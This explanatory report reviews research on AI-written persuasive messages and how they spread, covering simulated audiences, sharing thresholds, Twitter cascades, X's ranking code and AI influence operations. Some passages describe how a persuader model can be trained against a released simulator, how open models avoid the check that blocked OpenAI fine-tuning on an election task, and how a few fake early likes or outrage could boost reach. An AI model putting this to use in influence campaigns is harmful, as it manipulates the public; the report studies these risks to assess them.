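One protection is a test audience whose reactions are not used in training. El and Zou used new products, candidates and articles for their final comparison, but GPT-4o mini still played the audience. They acknowledge that a simulated audience may favour text that matches its own style. If so, that text would also score well in a test with the same audience.

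A different language model is a better choice for the hidden audience, but it may still be too similar to the training audience. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that a trained persuader also succeeded with target models that were not used in its training. This makes it less likely that the persuader had learned one model's peculiarities, but language models can share weaknesses because they are trained on similar text. The hidden audience should therefore work differently from the training audience. For example, the repeating program did well against both prompted models but came last against the target that updated its beliefs by formula.

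Training against several different simulators can also help. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), persuaders trained against a mixture of listeners changed beliefs more on held-out cases than persuaders trained only against listeners that update their beliefs by the rules of probability. The persuaders trained on the mixture apparently did better because they learned to anticipate objections and to use weak evidence more carefully. The listeners in that test were also simulated.

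Testing posts on people can catch faults that all the simulators share. A tester can compare posts from before training with posts from several later stages, both in the simulation and with fresh groups of human readers. If the later posts' advantage keeps growing in the simulation after it has stopped growing with people, the model is learning what works only on the simulator.

### Releasing the simulator

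Anyone with a simulator that rewards reach can train a model against it. El and Zou released their simulated environments, and one of their training runs takes an hour or two on a single graphics processor. When they tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI, OpenAI's service rejected the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks. People who train open models on their own machines don't have to pass this check.

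With today's simulators, the extra danger is probably modest. The only gain confirmed on people was about six percentage points in a choice between two sales pitches, and a campaign can already test messages on real readers. But the better a simulator predicts people, the more useful it is for training a manipulator. Moore and colleagues recognise this, and ask that anyone who optimises against such a simulator also limit the permitted tactics, keep people in charge and test for deception. Burmester considers the thesis's risk limited partly because the simulation leaves out how bots build up a following, but a simulator designed to measure reach would need to include that.

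A developer could keep the simulator private and let outsiders submit a few messages for scoring. This would make misuse harder and keep the test audience hidden. The developer would have to limit submissions, because someone who can score thousands of drafts and keep the best is already optimising against the simulator. However, outsiders could not look for faults in a hidden audience. For example, readers can question whether Dorothy from Kansas is a realistic voter only because El and Zou published her description.

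## What records of real sharing show about individual response

Every simulated audience needs a rule for how people respond when others share something. Researchers have spent more than a decade looking for that rule in platforms' records of what people actually did. The best-known studies date from 2011 to 2016, and the platforms they describe have changed a great deal since. Those studies shaped the question, and work from 2026 has revised some of the answers.

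### The exposure curve

An *exposure curve* gives p(k), the chance that someone who hasn't yet shared something will share it after the k-th of their neighbours does and before the next one does. If everyone in the blood bank's town were a deterministic node with Ana's threshold of three, p(1) and p(2) would be 0 and p(3) would be 1.

Romero, Meeder and Kleinberg (2011), in *Differences in the Mechanics of Information Diffusion Across Topics*, drew exposure curves for the 500 most widely used hashtags in more than three billion tweets. They counted someone as a user's neighbour if the user had addressed at least three tweets to them. On average, the chance of using a hashtag peaked at about 2% after two to four neighbours had used it, then declined.

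The curves differed by topic. Repeated exposure kept mattering for political hashtags, but its effect dropped quickly after the peak for conversational ones such as #cantlivewithout. Romero and colleagues attribute this to risk, since a political hashtag can alienate friends and people may want to see others use it first. A tester who uses one curve for every message would miss this difference. The study covers only hashtags that became popular, and its curves predict behaviour but do not show that neighbours caused it. Users may also have missed many of their neighbours' tweets.

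### Posts that people never noticed

Those missed tweets could explain why the average curve declines. In *The Simple Rules of Social Contagion*, Hodas and Lerman (2013) followed about 2,000 links on Twitter and 3,500 stories on Digg, a site where users voted for news stories. As more friends shared a link or voted for a story, the average response levelled off on Twitter and fell on Digg.

People who follow many accounts receive more exposures but overlook a larger share of them. Suppose light readers share after 4% of exposures and heavy readers after 1%, regardless of how many they have already had. If light readers make up 80% of the people at their first exposure and 10% of those at their fifth, the average sharing rate falls from 3.4% to 1.3% even though nobody has become less willing to share.

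The position of a post matters too. Twitter at that time put each new post at the top of the feed, so every share gave a reader another chance to notice the link. Digg left a story where the first friend's vote had placed it and only updated a badge showing how many friends had voted. For Twitter, Hodas and Lerman's model of the chance of sharing after n exposures is roughly

P = c · F(n) · [1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)]

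Here v₁ is the chance that the reader notices the first exposure, v₂ the second, and so on. These chances shrink as a post gets older and as the reader follows more accounts. The bracket is the chance of noticing at least one exposure. If Ana has a 50% chance of noticing one share and a 20% chance of noticing another, the bracket is 60%. F(n) is any extra effect of knowing that several friends have shared, and c sets the overall scale. The full model also adds a small allowance for people who find the link elsewhere.

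After Hodas and Lerman accounted for visibility, the chance of sharing rose with every exposure on both sites. F(n) made only a slight difference on Twitter but a large one on Digg, where the badge showed people what their friends had done. Digg users seemed to respond to the fraction of their friends who had voted rather than the number, as in Watts's model.

If Ana shares the blood bank's post after three neighbours have, she may have missed the first two shares. In that case her threshold is one, but it looks like three in the record. A tester who assumes she saw all three shares will overestimate what extra accounts achieve by adding social pressure and underestimate what better timing could do.

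### Fixed thresholds or chance

Even if researchers knew exactly what everyone saw, they could not tell from an exposure curve whether people behave deterministically. For example, two hypothetical towns could produce the same curve, with p(k) at 2% for every k. In the first, everyone has a 2% chance of sharing a post after each exposure. In the second, everyone has a fixed threshold, and 2% of people need one neighbour to share the post first, 2% of the rest need two, 2% of those still left need three, and so on.

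Fixed thresholds can also produce a falling curve. If 5% of people have a threshold of one, 5% have a threshold of two and the other 90% never share, the curve goes from 5% to 5.3% and then to zero. It drops to zero because everyone willing to share has already done so, not because the third exposure puts people off.

The difference between the towns affects uplift. If a campaign's accounts show the same post again to readers who ignored it, each reader in the first town has another 2% chance of sharing it. In the second town, the repeat has no effect because no additional neighbour has shared the post.

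A second, equally appealing post would distinguish the two towns. Everyone who shared the first post after one exposure would do the same again in the second town, but only 2% of them would in the first. Real posts vary in appeal, so researchers would need many posts per person and records of what appeared on each person's screen. According to *The Susceptibility Paradox in Online Social Influence* (2024), academics mostly can't get data on scrolling and clicking. Experiments such as the one in *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?* avoid the problem by asking each person how they would respond to each number of peers.

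Pooling data from people who respond differently can also create what looks like a threshold. In *Emergent contagion complexity*, Tang, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) simulated 256 people, none of whom had a threshold, in two communities with few links between them. At each step, every active neighbour had an independent 1% chance of activating a person in the first community and a 4% chance in the second. Yet a single curve fitted to everyone was S-shaped, like the noisy threshold that Macy and Evtushenko used.

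This happens because people with more active neighbours are more likely to belong to the more responsive community. The chance of acting is 1% for someone in the less responsive community with one active neighbour, and about 34% for someone in the more responsive community with ten. Suppose the less responsive community supplies 80% of the people with one active neighbour and 20% of those with ten. The pooled chance of acting then rises from 1.6% to about 29%, roughly eighteenfold, although each community's own response rises less than tenfold. A tester who put the pooled curve into a simulation would give the simulated audience a tipping point that the real one doesn't have.

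Tang and colleagues also found a way to detect the mixture. They fitted either one curve or several to part of the population, then tested how well each fit predicted the rest. Two curves predicted better than one when the data came from two simple responses, but not when everyone shared one S-shaped response. The method needs a known network and repeated observations of each person, and nobody has yet used it to identify such a mixture in real spreading data.

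Less detailed records may still rule out some explanations. *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks* (2023) describes a classifier that uses the pattern of a single simulated spread to tell independent exposures, thresholds and group effects apart. However, a single spread still can't separate fixed thresholds from chance.

### Responses that depend on history

Newer studies give more reasons to doubt that each person has one fixed threshold. *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (Tschofenig, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7.6 million tweets by 7,416 users from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, using language models to identify when each user first endorsed each of 15 conspiracy theories.

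For a user's first theory, additional neighbours sharing it soon stopped making a difference. For later theories, the adoption rate kept rising as more neighbours shared them, and with four or more it was almost double the rate with one. Endorsing a first theory also immediately raised a user's rate of adopting another to nearly 20 times that of users who had never endorsed any. The higher rate lasted about 17 days after the first adoption and about 38 days after the seventh.

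These users were an unusual group, because they had all posted one of two hashtags calling the virus a hoax. A news event that prompted several theories at once could also explain part of the jump. But if the pattern is real, a simulation that spreads one message at a time will underestimate how far a campaign of related messages spreads, because people who share one message become more likely to share the next.

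A person's response also depends on which neighbours have acted. Kozitsin and Proskurnikov (2026), in *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media*, studied 308 local news posts and about 290,000 users of VKontakte, a Russian social network. Users were more likely to like a post when the friends who had already liked it came from several unconnected groups. Once the researchers accounted for this and for likes by friends of friends, users were less likely to like a post when more of their friends had liked it. In a threshold model, three likes from one circle of friends count the same as three from separate circles.

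A rising curve doesn't prove influence either. In *Beyond the "Truth"*, Casanova and Alvarez (2026) found that Truth Social users were more likely to share an election rumour with each additional exposure, and they suggest that repetition makes a rumour seem truer. But people surrounded by rumour-sharers may have been keener on rumours to begin with, and a curve that pools all users can't separate the two explanations.

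Experiments can test whether exposures reinforce one another, because the researchers control the exposures. Kozitsin and Proskurnikov describe two, one using coordinated bots on Twitter and another covering a whole country. In both, several active peers together had more effect than they would have had if each exposure acted independently. So some reinforcement seems real, even if records of ordinary sharing exaggerate or hide it.

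These findings don't prove that people are inconsistent, because a strict rule could fit them all if it had enough inputs, such as what a person noticed, who shared the message and what the person posted last week. A simulation that includes only the number of sharing neighbours leaves those inputs out, so it should give each person some probability of responding at every count.

### A billion cascades on Twitter

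The sizes and shapes of whole cascades provide a separate check on threshold models. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) traced roughly a billion cascades of links to news, videos, pictures and petitions on Twitter over one year. Each cascade began when someone posted a link that nobody they followed had posted before. The researchers worked out whom each later sharer got the link from, and estimate that they were right about 95% of the time.

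The average cascade had 1.3 people, including the person who started it. About one in 4,000 reached 100 people, and one in 100,000 reached 1,000. Around 99% of sharing came from the people who started cascades or their immediate followers.

To tell a broadcast from a chain, the researchers measured a cascade's *structural virality*, the average number of steps between two of its sharers:

v = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ d(i, j)

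Here n is the number of sharers, d(i, j) is the number of links between sharers i and j in the tree of who got the post from whom, and the sum covers every ordered pair. If a celebrity posts a video and 1,000 followers repost it, almost any two sharers are two links apart, through the celebrity, so v is about 2. It is much higher when a post spreads through long branching chains.

For pictures and videos, the median stayed below 3 even among cascades of 10,000 people or more. Petitions had medians between 7 and 8, probably because few accounts with huge audiences post them. In every category, a cascade's size was at most weakly correlated with its shape, with correlations between about 0 and 0.2. A single large broadcast came closest to being a consistent source of popularity. Goldstein, Watts and Goel (2012), in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, had already found very similar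 patterns of spread across seven online settings, so this may not be limited to Twitter.

These Twitter cascades differ from those in Watts's model. They came in all sizes, and even the largest reached only a tiny fraction of the platform. In the model, inside the cascade window and near its upper edge, a post either stops almost at once or reaches a large part of the network. Near the lower edge, cascades come in all sizes, but large ones are too common. Watts's figure of 32 compares cascades of one exact size with those ten times as large. Under his rule, cascades above a given size are only about three times as common as those above ten times that size, compared with about 25 times as common on Twitter.

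Goel and colleagues ran about 100 billion simulations to see what could produce their data. In their model, each person who shared a post had the same chance of passing it to each follower, with no thresholds. In a simple random network, cascade sizes stayed close to the average. When some posts were much more appealing than others, a few cascades grew large, but only through long chains, unlike the real cascades. The best match came from a network with enormous hubs, in which each sharer would typically prompt only about 0.5 others. Even this version did not reproduce the full variety of cascade shapes.

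The comparison doesn't rule out thresholds, because nobody fitted a threshold model to these records. Watts's hubs also differ from Twitter's because his links run both ways, so a person with many neighbours is hard to persuade. On Twitter, a celebrity can have ten million followers while following only 50 accounts, which makes them both easy to reach and very influential. Still, the records suggest that ordinary posts sit well below the point where chains sustain themselves, and the very large uplifts in earlier examples came from posts on either side of that point.

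### How much wording matters

It is hard to measure the effect of wording by comparing posts from different people, because a famous person's posts spread further regardless of what they write. Tan, Lee and Pang (2014), in *The effect of wording on message propagation*, solved much of this problem by finding 1.77 million pairs of tweets in which the same person had posted the same link with different text. They kept only pairs posted within 12 hours of each other by people with more than 5,000 followers, because identical tweets posted under these conditions got similar numbers of retweets on average. Twitter still showed tweets in chronological order, so no ranking algorithm affected the results.

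The team then dropped the half of the pairs with the most similar text and kept only those with the largest gaps in retweets, which left 11,404. People who saw a sample of 100 pairs picked the more successful tweet 61.3% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A computer model was right about 66% of the time. Longer, more informative tweets tended to do better, as did tweets that asked people to retweet them.

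So wording has an effect that people can partly predict. Its typical size is harder to judge, because the researchers deliberately chose pairs with large gaps, some of which will have been due to luck. In nine out of ten of all the differently worded pairs, including those they discarded, the second tweet beat the first by fewer than 10 retweets or trailed it by fewer than 15. For a tweet with 30 retweets, the median in their data, a gap of 10 or 15 means an uplift U of about 1.3 or 1.5, and most pairs fell short of that.

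Luck can also make identical products differ in popularity. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the Music Lab experiment, in which 14,341 participants visited separate copies of the same song market. Stronger social influence widened the gap between hits and failures and made hits harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

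*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, showed some of them inverted popularity figures, so that unpopular songs appeared popular and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. An AI campaign that adds fake early shares could make a mediocre post look well written, so a test of wording has to keep visible share counts the same for the posts being compared.

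### What prediction can and cannot limit

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) used 852 million tweets to test how well the size of a cascade can be predicted before it begins. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in size that a prediction explains. Information about the content, including its topic and how well the same link had done before, gave an R² below 0.05. The author's past success alone gave nearly 0.48, the highest R² that any combination of predictors achieved.

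They then simulated cascades on a network resembling Twitter to find out how well a forecaster with perfect information could predict a post's spread. If all posts were equally appealing, knowing the author and the exact appeal gave an R² of about 0.93. When appeal varied by 15% around a low average, R² fell to 0.60. Small errors in judging a post's appeal lowered it further. Even without those errors, some variation remains because of the spreading process itself, so a better model of the audience could not remove it.

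These results don't rule out a large effect of wording, because the content measures covered things like a link's website and subject, not how the author phrased the tweet. A low R² is also compatible with a large average effect. In the earlier example, the press officer's post took off in 5% of runs and the language model's in 10%. Using the language model nearly doubled expected reach, yet who wrote the post would explain less than 1% of the variation between runs.

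Unpredictability does make an uplift harder to detect. In that example, a tester would need about 430 independent posts of each kind to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, and a single viral post is almost no evidence of its author's skill.

Forecasts of how far a post will spread improve greatly once people have begun sharing it, because posts that do well early tend to keep doing well. An AI campaign could therefore post many versions of a message and promote whichever spreads most at first, which would increase the message's reach without any version being better written.

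### The largest uplift to expect from wording

No study here measured U for an AI's wording, but the Twitter records allow a rough estimate. Let b be the average number of further sharers that each sharer prompts, and let better wording multiply everyone's chance of sharing by w. If b stays the same along the chain and is low enough for cascades to die out, the uplift in sharers other than the author is

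U = w(1 − b) / (1 − wb)

An average cascade of 1.3 people implies a b of about 0.23, because 0.3 of every 1.3 sharers got the post from someone else. Martin and colleagues needed a b between 0.2 and 0.3 to reproduce the average cascade in their own data. The table also includes the 0.5 from Goel and colleagues' best simulation.

| Increase in each reader's chance of sharing | U if b = 0.23 | U if b = 0.5 |
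|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 3 |
| 100% | 2.9 | Grows with the size of the population |

With b at 0.23, wording would have to make people more than four times as likely to share before a chain could sustain itself. Tan and colleagues' pairs suggest that rewording the same content seldom comes close to that. An uplift of up to about 1.5 from better wording alone is consistent with the evidence, but a repeatable uplift above 3 would be surprising for an ordinary post. A simulated uplift of 100 or 1,000 needs independent evidence that the audience really is close to a tipping point.

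This estimate has three weak points. Both tweets in each of Tan and colleagues' pairs came from the same person, so a language model could produce a wider range of quality than they observed. The estimate also uses an average b, although b varies between posts. Petitions spread through longer chains than pictures do, and a post whose spread is already close to self-sustaining could gain much more from the same improvement. Finally, the formula assumes that people receive posts only from those they follow, but many people now find posts in other ways.

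## Ranked feeds and reach that does not travel through followers

In the models so far, a post can reach Ana only through her neighbours. On most large platforms it can also reach her through a *ranked feed*, a stream of posts that the platform's algorithm chooses and orders for each user. The platform may leave out a post that three of Ana's neighbours have shared and show her one from an account that none of them follows. It also revises these choices as reactions come in, so which users see a post depends partly on how earlier viewers react to it. In Watts's model, the network is fixed before anyone posts and stays the same whatever the post says.

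### How X fills a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its For You feed, which is unusual for a large platform. It described the main steps in a May release (X, 2026) and has updated the code many times since. Two outsiders used AI to read later versions. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* covers the August release, and Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* covers one from December. Their figures come from the public code, which may not exactly match the code X runs.

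When Ana opens the app, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts she follows. A model finds others by turning her recent likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, doing the same for posts across the platform, and picking the posts whose numbers best match hers. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts from accounts she has blocked and posts she has already seen.

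Next, a model based on xAI's Grok estimates the chance that Ana will react to each post in each of dozens of ways, such as liking it, replying, copying its link or muting its author. The score is

score = Σ weight × chance of the reaction

In the December release, a like had a weight of 0.708, copying the link had a weight of 20, and tapping "not interested" had a weight of −55.72. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that Ana will like the blood bank's post, a 0.5% chance that she will copy its link and a 0.1% chance that she will tap "not interested". Multiplied by their weights, these chances add up to about 0.115. If the chance of "not interested" were 0.3%, the total would be close to zero. The weights multiply predictions about Ana, not counts of other people's actions, so a post with thousands of likes can still score badly for her.

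In the August release, the system then multiplied the score of a stranger's post, or of a repost by an account Ana follows, by 0.75. It also lowered the scores of an author's second and later posts. It then selected 50 posts, checked whether each was allowed to appear, and showed at most 35. The checks are stricter for strangers because, according to JOPR, 26 of them no longer apply once a user follows the author. The blood bank's followers could therefore see a post that the system hides from everyone else.

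These filters are a problem for simulations that give X users thresholds above one. Suppose Ana, whose threshold is three, sees the blood bank's post when her first neighbour reposts it, and scrolls past. Because the system merges reposts of the same post and removes posts she has already seen, the second and third neighbours' reposts may never appear in her For You feed. She may have to look elsewhere to learn that three neighbours have shared the post.

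### The thirty-second like

Although the scoring formula doesn't count likes, early likes affect a post's reach in other ways. The model that makes the predictions receives a post's like count as an input, according to codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*. It can therefore score the same post differently for someone who opens the app two hours later. Mick describes two effects that are more direct. If an account has fewer than 50,000 followers, X may show one of its new posts to strangers at around the sixteenth place in their feeds, and early likes help determine which post gets the place. This trial lasts for two hours or 200 views. A post's first and 32nd likes each open another route to strangers.

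Suppose the blood bank has 1,000 followers, all of whom see whichever version it posts. Of these followers, 3% like the press officer's version and 3.3% like the language model's. Nobody shares either version, so sharing thresholds play no part. Suppose also that the 32nd like leads X to show the post to 20,000 strangers, a number invented for this example.

On average, the press officer's post gets 30 likes and the model's gets 33. If each got exactly its average, 1,000 people would see the press officer's post and 21,000 would see the model's. But likes vary by chance, and the press officer's post would get at least 32 likes about 38% of the time, compared with about 59% for the model's. Expected reach is therefore about 8,600 people for the press officer's post and 12,900 for the model's, so U is 1.5. The table shows what happens when X changes the number of likes required.

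| Likes needed before strangers see the post | Press officer's expected reach | Model's expected reach | Uplift U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20,600 | 20,900 | 1.01 |
| 32 | 8,600 | 12,900 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 1,010 | 1,060 | 1.05 |

The posts and readers are the same in every row. Both versions nearly always clear the bar when it is low, and neither does when it is high. The tipping point is in the platform's rule rather than people's thresholds, so even a perfect survey of the town wouldn't reveal it.

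X also changes its rules often, so an uplift measured there one month may not hold the next. The weight for "not interested" was −43.2 in August and had changed four times by early December. The small-account trial was open only to authors with fewer than 1,000 followers in August, but the limit has since risen to 50,000. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*, discussing Twitter's 2023 release, also noted that platforms tend to adjust their ranking weights frequently.

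Some of the rules target the kind of text an AI campaign might produce. X has an "llm slop" label for AI-written replies under large accounts, and other labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to its description, X ignores predicted replies when it ranks a post labelled as fishing for them. Mick couldn't confirm that this penalty is active, because its final switch isn't in the public code. If the penalty is active, a model trained to provoke replies could lose reach because of X's ranking rules rather than anything its readers do.

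Hostile reactions can also increase a post's reach. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that the For You feed wrongly counts outrage as interest, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). An AI could therefore increase a post's reach by making it more annoying, even if the post persuaded fewer people.

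### What resharing contributed on Facebook

The best evidence on how much reach comes from resharing is a series of studies that Meta and academics conducted around the 2020 US election. In *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting Facebook users to feeds without reshared posts for three months. Those users saw substantially less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They also clicked and reacted less, and knew less about the news. Their political attitudes and level of polarisation did not change significantly.

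So resharing, the process that threshold models describe, carried a good deal of political news, but it would have been wrong to infer persuasion from the difference in exposure. A companion experiment showed some users posts in chronological order, and Princeton SPIA (2023) reports that this also had no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

The reshare experiment measured what happens to one person's feed while nearly everyone else's stays the same. It can't show how far a message would travel if nobody saw reshares, because people outside the experiment kept passing posts along. It also removed every reshare, whatever its content, so it provides little evidence about the effect of better wording.

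In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) reconstructed who reshared from whom for about a billion posts between July 2020 and February 2021. More than 110 million users published or reshared these posts, according to Reissman's *A New Study Uncovers How Information Spread on Facebook*. Most content spread by broadcast, mainly from Pages, the public profiles that organisations and celebrities use to post to all their followers at once. Misinformation relied more on a small number of very active users, who passed it along in long chains. It spread more slowly than other political content, but the chains still reached millions of people.

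A threshold model therefore suits Facebook's misinformation better than it suits most of Facebook's other content. Even for misinformation, the model would have needed a variable for changes in the platform's moderation. González-Bailón and colleagues attribute some of the slower spread to periods of aggressive content moderation before the election. If a tester had posted the press officer's version in a month of lighter moderation and the AI's version during one of these periods, the comparison would have measured the effect of Facebook's moderation as well as the writing.

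The study covers only posts that at least one person reshared, so it leaves out posts that Facebook showed to many people but nobody reshared. Both studies also describe Facebook in 2020, when recommended posts from strangers took up less of the feed than they do now.

### What AI campaigns have reached

Most public evidence about real AI-assisted campaigns suggests that they struggle to find an audience. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the network analysis company Graphika, reviewed influence operations linked to Russia, China and other actors. AI had made the operations faster and larger but not better. They produced videos with stiff synthetic presenters, articles with prompts left in by mistake, and near-identical headlines across many fake news sites. Judging by public engagement figures, they reached few real users outside their own networks.

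However, engagement is a poor measure of exposure on a platform that recommends videos to strangers. Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy still say it failed to gain organic engagement, because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. The network had made more than 4,500 videos by 2023, so they may have averaged around 27,000 views each. Some of those views may also be fake, but if YouTube recommended the videos to people who watched without commenting, the campaign had wide reach and little engagement. In the same report, a set of channels with AI-generated celebrity voices gained views without gaining likes or comments, and the French agency VIGINUM says the Russian operation CopyCop had very high visibility despite minimal engagement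 with its posts.

The report also can't supply a value for U, because it has no matched campaigns that didn't use AI and covers only operations that someone caught, which are likely to be the clumsier ones. The comparison also has to account for volume. If AI lets a campaign publish ten times as many posts and each gets half as many views, the uplift per post is 0.5 but total views rise fivefold.

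A study of individual posts on X suggests the opposite. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) compared AI-generated and conventional misinformation among 91,452 misleading posts that users had flagged through Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking system. The AI-generated posts tended to come from smaller accounts but were more likely to go viral. They were also more often entertaining and slightly less believable. This is consistent with the feed showing amusing fakes to many people who didn't follow the accounts that posted them, though the study doesn't establish how the posts spread. The sample probably leaves out AI fakes that nobody saw, because it includes only posts that caught a fact-checker's attention. The Graphika report has the opposite bias, because Graphika looked for campaigns whether or not they had an audience.

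*Five Myths About Influence Operations* (2026) measures how much of their own reach campaigns produce, using 25,076,853 tweets from 9,071 accounts in seven government-run campaigns. Among posts in the top percentile for reach, the campaigns' own accounts supplied between 0.10% and 5.31% of that reach, depending on the campaign. The rest came from accounts outside the known operation. Some of these could be unidentified parts of the same campaign, and the study does not determine whether any are.

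These percentages show where the reach came from, not what would have happened without the campaign's accounts, so a small percentage doesn't mean the accounts had little effect. Suppose the blood bank's post has 30 real likes and a campaign adds two fake ones, which is enough for the feed to show it to another 20,000 people. The two fake accounts make up about 0.01% of the post's audience, but without them it would have reached only the blood bank's 1,000 followers. To measure the accounts' effect, a tester has to remove them and run the feed again, which isn't possible with an archive of old tweets.

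The study also found that moral and emotional language, which many accounts of online propaganda say makes posts spread, predicted engagement in these campaigns no better than a meaningless placebo did. The operations followed scripts and rarely seemed to learn from which posts did well. The study warns that a campaign using language models to learn from feedback would behave differently, so the study's percentages may not apply to such a campaign.

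### Adding a feed to a threshold model

A threshold model can include a feed if it separates seeing a post from sharing it. One simple version gives Ana's chance of seeing the post at each step as

e = 1 − (1 − v)^m × (1 − h(R) × 2^(−t/H))

In the first part, which covers the network, m is the number of Ana's neighbours who have just shared the post, and v is the chance that she notices each share. In the second part, which covers recommendations, h(R) is the chance that the feed shows a brand-new post with R reactions to someone with no tie to the sender, t is the post's age, and H is the time in which that chance halves. If v is 1 and h is 0, Ana sees everything her neighbours share and nothing else, as in Watts's model. If h(R) is 2% and the post has aged by one half-life, Ana has a 1% chance of seeing it even if none of her neighbours has shared it. If two neighbours have just shared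 it and v is 30%, her chance is about 51%. For X, a tester would also set h to zero after 48 hours, when, according to Mick, the For You feed drops a post.

Under a strict threshold rule, these recommendations could multiply the number of people who see a post without adding any sharers. Ana would see the post, find that no neighbours had shared it, and do nothing. Real people share things they find on their own, so the model needs either a small chance of sharing on sight or a threshold that responds to the post's like count. The choice matters a lot, and the urn experiments are only a rough guide to it because participants saw how many of four peers had acted, not how many strangers had.

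The estimate of uplift from the Twitter records assumed that each sharer prompted an average of 0.23 others to share, all of them followers. Suppose a feed adds, for each sharer, another 0.3 who don't follow that person. The 0.3 is invented, but the table shows how much the estimate depends on how the feed behaves.

| Increase in each reader's chance of sharing | U with followers only | U if the feed shows both posts to the same number of strangers per share | U if the feed also shows the better post to proportionally more strangers |
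|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.15 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 3.4 | Grows until the feed drops the post |

If wording makes people 20% more likely to share a post, the feed in the last column also shows it to 20% more strangers, each of whom is 20% more likely to pass it on. Each person who posts or shares it then prompts an average of 0.708 others to share it, up from 0.53. Over 1,000 posts, that makes about 2,425 sharers besides the authors, up from 1,128. An uplift above 3 from wording alone would therefore be less surprising with a feed like this than where posts travel only through followers. A feed that gives each author a fixed number of views, whatever people think of the post, will instead hold U close to 1.

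X's release includes a pipeline that anyone can run, from finding candidate posts to ranking them, and a small trained version of the ranking model. A tester could run the same simulated users and posts through this pipeline with August's weights and then with December's, and see whether the uplift, U, changed. The result would show how sensitive U is to the ranking rule, but not its value on the real platform.

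### What outsiders cannot see

The small model is no substitute for the one X uses. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, lists the parts X held back, including the live model's trained parameters, the store of who follows whom, the instructions for the system that classifies posts, and several of the cut-offs for hiding posts. The guide is a weak authority because it is anonymous, but X also describes the released model as a miniature. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* doubts that releasing part of the code makes X's ranking clear, partly because Grok's role in it is uncertain. X says it has removed every hand-written rule for judging a post's relevance and now relies on the model. If so, the published weights show how X combines the predictions but not why the model predicts that Ana will like one post and ignore another.

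Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* that the August release came with a tool that shows people any labels on their accounts or posts that might limit visibility. The blood bank could use it to check whether X had restricted its post. A tester would also need to know which users X showed the post to, in what position, whether each came to it through a neighbour or a recommendation, and which of them scrolled past. Without a record of the people who saw a post and did nothing, nobody can tell whether readers disliked the post or the feed never showed it to them.

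Even complete records of this kind would show only what happened. Finding out how the press officer's post would have spread in place of the model's takes an experiment, usually one the platform agrees to run, as Meta did in 2020. Posting both versions from the same account isn't a clean substitute, because the second version reaches followers who have already seen the first, and X's code lowers the scores of an author's later posts.

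X would not have to build much to run such an experiment. JOPR found a function in the August code that assigns each pairing of a post and a viewer to one of 100 fixed groups and can withhold the post in a chosen percentage of them. The public code sets that percentage to zero, but X could use the function to hide a campaign's posts from a random set of strangers and measure how much of the campaign's reach depended on recommendations.

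## How the cases compare, and what a sound test would include

*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) describes a small simulated platform on which 12 language-model agents write short posts, vote on one another's posts and see the most-liked ones in the next round. The table compares this platform with the other models, experiments and test beds.

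| Study | How a person decides | How a message enters | What is counted | Baseline | Checked against people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granovetter | Acts once enough of the crowd has | Through people with a threshold of 0 | People active at the end | A crowd with one threshold changed | Only in Dozier's village records |
| Watts | Acts once a set share of neighbours has | One random person acts first | Size and frequency of cascades | Other networks and thresholds | No |
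| Macy and Evtushenko | Chance of acting rises around a threshold | Anyone may act unprompted | People active at a given step | The same crowds under the strict rule | No |
| Karsai and colleagues | Acts once a share of contacts has, or never | People start unprompted at a steady rate | Buyers of Skype credit | None | Fitted to Skype's records |
| *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?* | As participants answered for 0 to 4 peers | Two linked people adopt first | Final share of adopters | Other products and networks | Decisions yes, spread no |
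| Tanase and colleagues | Threshold estimated from choices | Through chosen seeds | Adopters relative to cost | Other ways of choosing seeds | Decisions yes, spread no |
| Hitz and colleagues | Threshold estimated from choices by people or language models | Through chosen or random seeds | Share of adopters | An all-human network | Decisions yes, spread no |
| Shirani and Bayati | A language model reads a feed | The platform shows a reminder | Turnout | No reminder | Yes, and the direct effect was ten times too large |
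| Baumann and Starnini | A language model sees a post and two numbers | Through random seeds | Agents who share | Other posts | No |
| *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* | A language model reads a feed | The most-followed account argues a case | Agents whose belief score rose | The model's answer outside the network | No |
| Olejnik and colleagues | A formula uses a language model's ratings | 1,000 campaign accounts | Average belief, people contacted | The same run without the campaign | No |
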